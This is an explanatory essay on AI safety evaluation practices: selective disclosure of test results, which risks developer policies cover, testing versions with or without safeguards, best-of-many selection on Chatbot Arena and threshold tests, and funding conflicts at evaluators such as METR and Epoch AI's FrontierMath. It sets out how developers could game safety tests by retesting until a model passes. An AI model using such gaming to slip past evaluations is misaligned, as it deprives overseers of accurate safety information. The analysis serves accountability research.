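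Developers also withhold some of their own safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on accounts from current and former staff, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the laboratory had become cautious about papers that might help competitors. They said it was also cautious about papers that might make Gemini look worse than rival models, which is not a concern about trade secrets.

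Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that harmless reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished work. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing work left unpublished for these reasons from research that a company withholds to protect its image.

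### Why silence does not expose bad results

Hiding a bad result would be pointless if readers distrusted every developer that did not publish its results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate papers in 1981 when to expect this distrust. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with higher scores for safer models, and all scores are equally common. Developers can publish their true score or stay silent, but they cannot lie. Each wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

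If all developers stayed silent, readers would assume an average score of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would realise that the developers still silent scored between 0 and 50, and would lower their estimate to 25. Developers with scores above 25 would then publish too, and the estimate would fall again. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

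The argument fails if some developers have a legitimate reason for silence and readers cannot tell which ones. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who might have no information to disclose. The same reasoning applies to a developer that has not run the test or cannot publish its score without revealing a real secret.

Suppose 50 out of 100 developers cannot publish, and their scores are no better or worse than the others'. The other 50 will publish a score only if it is higher than readers' estimate for a silent developer. Call that estimate *t*. On average, *t*/2 of these 50 developers have scores below *t*, so they stay silent, and their average score is *t*/2. The silent group also includes the 50 developers that cannot publish, whose average is 50. The estimate must equal the average for the whole silent group:

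*t* = (50 × 50 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (50 + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, so *t* = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. Developers that can publish therefore hide every score below about 41. About 21 of the 71 silent developers are hiding a bad result, and those developers score about 21 on average. Readers estimate every silent developer's score at about 41, so they underrate a safe developer that cannot publish.

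The general formula is *t* = 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*), where *q* is the share of developers that cannot publish. Even a small share makes a difference:

| Developers out of 100 that cannot publish | Score below which the others stay silent | Developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 50 | 41 | 21 |
| 90 | 49 | 5 |

If only one developer in 100 has a legitimate reason not to publish, nine others can withhold results by appearing to have the same reason. When such reasons are common, fewer developers choose to withhold results, mainly because fewer are able to publish.

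When a company reports no safety tests, readers can't easily tell whether it ran any. The system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have skipped the tests or run them without publishing the results, and that outsiders had no way to know which. Skipping tests may be just as worrying as hiding a bad score.

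The model assumes that readers notice a missing report and know how common legitimate silence is. Many customers probably do neither, which makes hiding a bad result easier. The model also leaves out reasons a developer may publish bad news, such as building trust or complying with a law. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts in August. He considered the report a moderately positive sign, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

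An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by telling readers whether a redaction affected its conclusions. METR's redaction statements do this, so a developer can withhold harmless information without appearing to hide a bad result. But in the Frontier Risk Report exercise, METR allowed companies to withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the release of their information. There is no sign that any company did so. If one had withdrawn because METR's private findings were bad, readers could not have told it apart from a company that never took part.

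## How the choice of tests is shaped

The choice of tests can matter as much as later cuts to a report, because developers have no results to report from a test they never run. Developers choose which risks their safety policies cover, which version of a model outsiders may test and which finished tests to report. Customers also influence the choice of tests by asking for some assurances and not others.

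### The risks in developers' policies

A developer's own safety policy largely determines which dangers it tests for before a release. If the policy leaves a risk out, it sets no danger level for that risk, and a bad result is less likely to hold up a launch. METR compared twelve such policies in December 2025 and listed the risks each one covers. Some of the labels are broad, so these counts are approximate:

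| Risk | Policies covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

Developers likely chose to focus their tests on weapons and cyberattacks because the harm could be enormous. Commercial interest explains this focus poorly, since a bad result can be expensive, as OpenAI found when Astra's hacking ability delayed parts of its release.

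Commercial interest may explain which tests are missing better than which are run. The qualities that make a chatbot pleasant and persuasive might count as faults in a test for manipulation, and few companies want a reason to remove those qualities. This is an inference from incentives, and Google is a counterexample, since its policy covers harmful manipulation.

Cohere's policy is the only one of the twelve policies that does not mention biological or chemical weapons. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which could face lawsuits over insecure code or a discriminatory decision, so its list fits its customers' worries.

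Developers can also change their policies. In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that an outside review had found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Research on products in use

Companies' published research also concentrates on some risks more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a Social Science Research Council study, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these papers as work on safety and reliability.

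Companies' safety research increasingly focused on work done before release, such as training models to behave well and testing them. To find research on the risks of products in use, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By that count, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities') covered these high-risk areas.

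Universities therefore did little of this work either. The differences are larger within particular areas, as the study's counts show when divided by each group's total output:

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
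| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes problems customers notice quickly, such as invented facts and coding errors. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although lawsuits had already accused the company Character.ai of designing addictive bots.

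The study is weaker evidence about safety tests than about research papers. The researchers left out system cards, and their keyword search misses papers that use other words. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a belief among researchers that rare catastrophes matter more than everyday harms. Limited access to data is another reason, because developers hold the records of how people use their products, and university researchers mostly have to work from press reports and a few collections of old conversations.

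### What customers ask for

Customers are most likely to ask about harms to their own business. A law firm loses clients if a model leaks its documents. But if the model helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims are other people, and the firm may never learn that its supplier was involved. Customers therefore have much less reason to ask for a weapons test than for a data security test, even if the weapons risk is far more serious.

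Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests that companies buying AI ask suppliers what data trained the model, how they handle users' information and how they monitor the model after release. It advises law firms to ask how the supplier stores documents, and HR departments to ask about bias in screening job applications. A supplier could answer all of these questions without testing for catastrophic risks.

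Developers' staff describe similar priorities. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One at a for-profit company said that evaluations of social harms are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee explained that businesses focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation and their usual risk management already covers it. Bias and unequal performance get less attention because they are less closely tied to reputation.

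Direct accounts of commercial motives like these are rare, but ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common the motives are. The questions were also about social harms such as bias and privacy violations, and the interviewees might have described tests for biological weapons differently.

Business customers may also make developers more open. The three most transparent companies in Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 78 points out of 100, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others in the middle group averaged 36. Customers' questions may help explain the gap, but these three companies also don't make the most capable models, so they may have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

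### Which version outsiders may test

Even when a developer allows a test, the result depends on whether the tester receives the version customers use or a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safeguards. Suppose model A can answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but complies with only 10% of requests, while model B can answer 10% and complies with 80%. If refusals are unrelated to what the models know, both give useful answers to 8% of the questions. If someone gets around the safeguards, A answers 80% and B answers 10%.

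A developer that publishes only the 8% figure makes the two models look equally safe. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compared what companies had reported about their models before and after adding safeguards:

| Model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Tests before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 | Tests of a "low-refusal" version, which Anthropic did not clearly define |
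| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Tests after safeguards only |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | Basic tests after safeguards only |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | A brief statement that Meta had found no meaningful help for attackers |
| DeepSeek's R1 | No safety tests |

Developers have since replaced these models. Some now report more, such as SecureBio's tests of Astra both with and without safeguards, but the choice is still up to the developer.

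Bowen and colleagues wanted to measure four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry, but no developer had given them a version without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the ordinary versions to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70% to 75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

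A knowledge test alone would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same class, although GPT-4o was much more willing to help. The exercise was a demonstration, not a full safety evaluation. Because the questions were mild, the results may understate what an unrestricted model knows, and a model that complies with a request may still answer incorrectly.

A developer has good reasons to be careful with an unrestricted version of a model, since a stolen copy could help criminals and customers will never use that version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers report capability results for both the unrestricted and restricted versions to approved government bodies. That would protect the details, though the public would still rely on the government's judgement.

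### Which finished tests developers report

Reuel and colleagues also compared what developers and outsiders publish about seven social impacts, including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental cost. They examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. For each impact, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a concrete result with a well-explained method. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

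The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each impact, so they included a study of bias because it covered bias. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, and the report scored zero for every impact it left out. Even so, the scores show that someone relying only on developers' reports would learn little about most of these impacts.

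A decline in one company's reporting over time is better evidence of selective reporting, because the company has already shown that it knew how to run and report the test. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. An interviewee at a for-profit developer said of bias, "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." As with DeepSeek's V3.2, readers cannot tell whether a company stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing them.

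The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers disclosure more broadly. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items, five of which concern risks. Those five ask whether the company discloses:

- the risks it considered
- its risk test results, at the time of release
- the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests
- the outside bodies that tested the model before release
- the parties it hired to evaluate risks.

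Most companies tested their main models extensively, but outsiders could make only limited use of the results. Companies often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat a test, and only some let outsiders test models before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

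The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of this fall may have occurred because the researchers raised the index's standard for several items, added new items and included different companies. Exame, which still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026, also advised caution about the comparison. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

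### Private tests on a public ranking

The best documented example of choosing among finished tests concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a 20-point lead means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

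Developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's tests came shortly before it released Llama 4. A developer could compare the scores of its private versions and publish only the best one. The paper also found no guarantee that the version on the ranking was the one available to the public.

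Publishing only the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose their scores vary by chance around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability that all *n* scores fall below some level *x* is the probability for one score, multiplied by itself *n* times. The best score is as likely to be above *x* as below it when

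*P*(one score below *x*)^*n* = 0.5

For ten versions, the probability for one score must be 0.5^(1/10), or 93.3%. On a bell curve, 93.3% of scores fall below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which here means 15 points. The same calculation for 27 versions gives 19.5 points. The average best score, which requires a longer calculation, is slightly higher:

| Equal versions tested | Average lead of the best score over the true average |
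|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking with two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which fits a standard deviation of about 10. A 17-point gap is therefore unsurprising. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the ranking and competes with the companies they criticise.

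The ranking's operator, LMArena, disputed several of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that the scores of the identical copies overlapped within their margins of error. It also says that rules published in March 2024 let any developer test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions raises a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

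The two sides disagree about the size of the gain mainly because they assume different amounts of variation in scores between versions. LMArena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, in one passage about 50 points from 20 versions, which would require a standard deviation of about 27. LMArena objected that they had chosen the variation in the simulation arbitrarily. The simulated versions also differed in real quality, so some of the gain would remain after new votes. LMArena considers that part useful because it helps developers find their best model.

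LMArena has the better argument about luck, provided that enough people vote after the release. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). But it still gives the private results only to the developer, so the public does not learn how many versions did worse. A preliminary score can also attract customers and press coverage before new votes correct it.

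### How far this applies to safety tests

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is dangerous. Singh and colleagues did not examine safety tests, so their findings are not evidence that any developer has selected safety scores in this way. But the same arithmetic would apply. If a lower score means less danger, the best-scoring of ten equally safe versions would look about 15 points safer than it is.

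The effect could be larger when a model has to pass a fixed limit. Suppose a policy allows release if a danger score is below 50, and the true average for every version is 60. With a standard deviation of 10, each version has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%, and with 27 versions it is about 99%. A developer might do this without intending to cheat, by adjusting the model and retesting until it passes.

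Several features of safety testing reduce this problem. When developers test for dangerous abilities, many try to find the most a model can do. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include this aim. Taking the highest danger score from many attempts errs on the side of caution, because it makes a model look more dangerous. Developers also gain less publicity from a good safety score than from first place in a popular ranking.

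Choosing the safest of several versions is also a good idea if they really differ, but the developer shouldn't publish the winning score as if it came from a single test. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new questions and saying how many versions it tried. Selection by luck is probably most dangerous in tests with few questions or attempts, because their scores vary most. Outside testers with only a few days often have to use such tests.

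### Cost, expertise, methods and law

Many gaps in testing have causes other than a wish to protect sales. A small developer may not have the specialists that biological tests need. A non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked the research staff to evaluate social harms. Another interviewee said that designing new methods took an enormous amount of time.

Nobody has a good way to test for some harms yet. Bias depends heavily on the setting, so a general test may reveal little about how a model would treat job applicants at a particular company. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over months, which makes it hard to detect before release. A developer could study it after release using its own usage records, so a lack of methods is a weaker excuse for not studying it then.

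The law also affects which risks developers test for. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, so a company that concentrates on those may be responding to the law more than to the market. Liability can discourage companies from looking for other risks. Strauss and colleagues note that detailed usage records could reveal bias or privacy leaks and expose a company to lawsuits.

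Environmental reporting helps separate these explanations, although energy use is not a safety risk in the sense used here. Developers' reports averaged 2.25 out of 3 on environmental cost in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The first figure covers only four models and the second eleven, but a lack of methods can't explain so large a decline, because developers had already shown they could report these costs. One interviewee said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Trade secrecy may also have contributed, since energy figures can help a rival estimate how much computing power went into a model.

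## What is known when the developer pays the evaluator

Developers choose which outsiders test their models, and some pay them. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to judge that developer's models leniently. Even if it refuses fees, an evaluator may need the developer's permission to test, or may share friends and donors with the developer's staff, and those ties could also affect its report.

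### Where evaluators get their money

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, charges developers for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any job where payment depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation.

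These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but an evaluator may still want repeat business. Even if the fee for this year's report is fixed in advance, next year's contract may depend on whether the client liked the report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with bad news has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, fears that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. Freedman has a stake in this argument because Fathom promotes a licensing scheme for evaluators. Neither man gave an example of an evaluator that had softened a report to keep a client.

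Some evaluators also raise money from investors. Irregular, one of the companies that tested GPT-6 Astra, announced $80 million of investment in September 2025, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on work in particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. An evaluator with cash reserves can more easily withstand losing a client. But its investors expect growth, and few companies develop the most capable models. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, so it gains when a company that Irregular tests does well.

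METR relies mainly on donations. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months on 14 August 2026. Its tax filing shows contributions of $13.6 million for the whole of 2024, though the two figures are not quite comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR received an earlier grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million of the $38 million raised for joint work with the research institute RAND.

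Developers support METR in kind, with what METR calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so free tokens are worth money.

Giving METR free tokens to test the developer's own model is like lending a car to a reviewer, and is hard to object to. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to pay for them. METR has not published the value of the tokens, so outsiders cannot compare it with the donations.

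Governments pay for some evaluations too. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a technical contract with the European AI Office. Public funding frees an evaluator from having to please a paying client, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to see an unreleased model.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, is funded by both donations and contracts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, totalling about $47.8 million since June 2022. It also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and, on a small scale, Anthropic. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its partners, and puts any profit into its own work. Its diversified investment portfolio includes AI and semiconductor stocks, which give it a small stake in the industry's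 success.

Scale AI has a different conflict, because a developer partly owns it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had already agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and to run them for developers. Meta's stake carries no votes, but it gives Scale a reason to favour Meta's models. Rivals also have to consider whether to show Scale their unreleased models when a competitor owns part of the company. There is no public evidence that Scale changed a safety result because of the investment.

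Ownership and fees are only two ways for an evaluator to depend on a developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that an evaluator may rely on one company for most of its contracts, or its employees may hope to work there later. Evaluators also recruit from developers, and these recruits may own shares in their old employer that they cannot yet sell.

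Koivula and Tlaie compare these conflicts with the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Accenture has a similar double role at Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate safety while Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This double role justifies scrutiny, but it is not evidence that Accenture has ignored a problem.

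### Why donations do not buy access

An evaluator can replace a lost fee with money from another client or a donor, but only a model's developer can let it test the model before release. Developers may therefore have more influence over evaluators through access than through payment. If OpenAI stopped giving METR tokens, METR could buy them with its $71 million in donations, but it could not buy an early checkpoint that OpenAI refused to share.

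A developer that controls access can also set the evaluator's working conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. If an evaluator insists on a month, the developer may refuse access and invite someone less demanding.

A well-known evaluator probably has some leverage of its own. If METR published a critical report and OpenAI then cut off its access, journalists and legislators would notice. A small or new evaluator has less protection because few people would know it had lost access.

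Evaluators also rely on the developer's employees to explain how a model works and what has gone wrong with it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, according to CNBC. It is unclear which account is right. If employees do become more cautious, evaluators could learn less from them even with the same contractual access.

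### METR and Anthropic's circle

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted every leading developer to let in. Critics soon objected that METR was too close to Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to the company, according to the Argentine news site El Destape.

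Some of those links are personal. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff of AI developers. NPR reports, citing METR's own disclosure, that some of the people directly involved in one evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rule.

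Some of METR's staff used to work at the companies it studies. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names Joe Benton, who had just arrived from Anthropic, and Josh Engels, from Google DeepMind. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because evaluators need people with the right expertise. Former employees may also know better than outsiders where a developer's problems lie, though the need for expertise does less to explain a shared office.

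METR has indirect financial links to Anthropic. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which received funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

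Gyges believes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

In a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass made the broader claim that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. It also cited estimates by *Forbes* that Moskovitz and Tuna had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic to an unnamed non-profit vehicle. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

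A stake of 0.8% would have been worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If bad news about safety lowered the company's value by 1%, the holder would lose about $77 million, slightly more than METR raised in six months. So the holder's financial interest could be large even if the link between Anthropic and METR is indirect. But the loss would reduce money already set aside for charity, and nobody has produced evidence that a donor asked METR to protect Anthropic.

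METR has responded to such concerns mostly with rules. It cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule used to be looser, as Barnes had written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, but not senior decision-makers, if they supplied less than half its funding. METR also has a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot reduce. The donors listed on its website include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Coefficient Giving isn't listed, though METR says the list leaves out many supporters.

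These rules answer the accusation that Anthropic pays METR well, but they do much less to address friendships and shared offices. METR has publicly criticised how Anthropic worded and supported its risk reports, which is some evidence against the stronger claim that METR protects the company. However, this criticism cannot show what a more distant evaluator would have said.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

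The best documented dispute over developer funding concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI published it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI kept most of the problems secret so that developers could not train models on the answers.

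On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI released a new version of its paper on the benchmark the same day, which thanked OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned that support. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on LessWrong that most of the contributing mathematicians had not heard about OpenAI's funding. TechCrunch reported that Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. She said most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

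Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but had not done so consistently and had not named the company.

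OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was verbal. Even without training on the problems, a developer could test several versions of a model on them and announce only the best score, as happened on Chatbot Arena. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3. Readers in December did not know that OpenAI had the problems, so they had no reason to ask how it had used them.

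Epoch AI made several changes:

- It set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could check whether models did worse on them.
- It ran its own tests of OpenAI's models and published the scores.
- It committed itself to disclosing any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

Before it accepts a partner, Epoch AI also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has continued to work with OpenAI, and its list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on the same benchmark. Philanthropic money now also supports part of the project, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements.

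### Why the two o3 scores differed

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a much lower score:

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Version of o3 | Unreleased | The one sold to customers |
| Set-up | OpenAI's own, with heavy use of computing power | Epoch AI's own |

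Epoch AI offered innocent explanations for OpenAI's high score. OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power for each problem, or tested it on an easier set of problems. With more computing power, a model can reason for longer or make several attempts. OpenAI had disclosed its heavy use of computing power in December, when its employee Mark Chen said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

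The different problem sets cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% on 290 is 29, so the released model solved fewer problems on the larger set than OpenAI's version had solved on the smaller one. In that case, differences in the model or computing power must account for the rest. OpenAI staff said the released version put more weight on speed and everyday use. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score close to the one Epoch AI found.

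Epoch AI's result is also some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, because a model that had memorised them would probably have scored well above 10%. The result does not rule out such training for the unreleased December version.

FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, not safety. OpenAI stood to gain from a high score, whereas a developer usually gains from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. The case is good evidence that a contract can stop an evaluator from naming its funder while the public is judging a result, but weak evidence that the funding changed the result, and Epoch AI itself published the less flattering score.

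### Whether payment changes results

No published study appears to measure whether funding changes the results of AI safety evaluations. Comparing METR's reports written with and without a developer's involvement would not show whether it does, because the two groups cover different companies' models and METR took no payment for either.

To test properly whether payment by the developer affects evaluators' conclusions, researchers would give the same checkpoint to two groups of evaluators with the same time and tools, one paid by the developer and the other by a neutral fund. If 50% of the neutral group's reports were favourable and payment by the developer raised this to 64%, researchers would need about 200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but METR's catalogue holds 15 reports.

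Medicine has enough studies to compare those sponsored by manufacturers with others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and devices. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In the review, favourable results were 27% more common among industry-sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 1.27), so if 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 industry studies would.

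| What the studies reported | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |

The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsors' studies made products look less harmful. Its interval extends well above and below 1, the ratio that means no difference.

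Industry studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the difference in results. But the conclusions of industry studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A sponsor can influence a well-run study through decisions that the usual checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Part of the difference in results may be innocent, because companies may choose to pay for studies of products that are more likely to work.

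As in medicine, an AI developer that pays for an evaluation can choose which question the evaluator asks and influence the wording of the report's conclusion. The comparison between the two fields holds best for these decisions. If medicine is a guide, bias may enter through them as well as through the scoring, so an evaluation with sound methods could still give too favourable an impression.

The comparison with drug trials fails in an important way, because careless testing often hurts a drug manufacturer but helps an AI developer. A badly run trial often misses a real benefit, whereas a badly run test for dangerous abilities often misses a real danger. An evaluator could therefore please a developer by trying less hard, without altering any results. The review's figures on harms are the most comparable to safety test results, but they are also its least certain.

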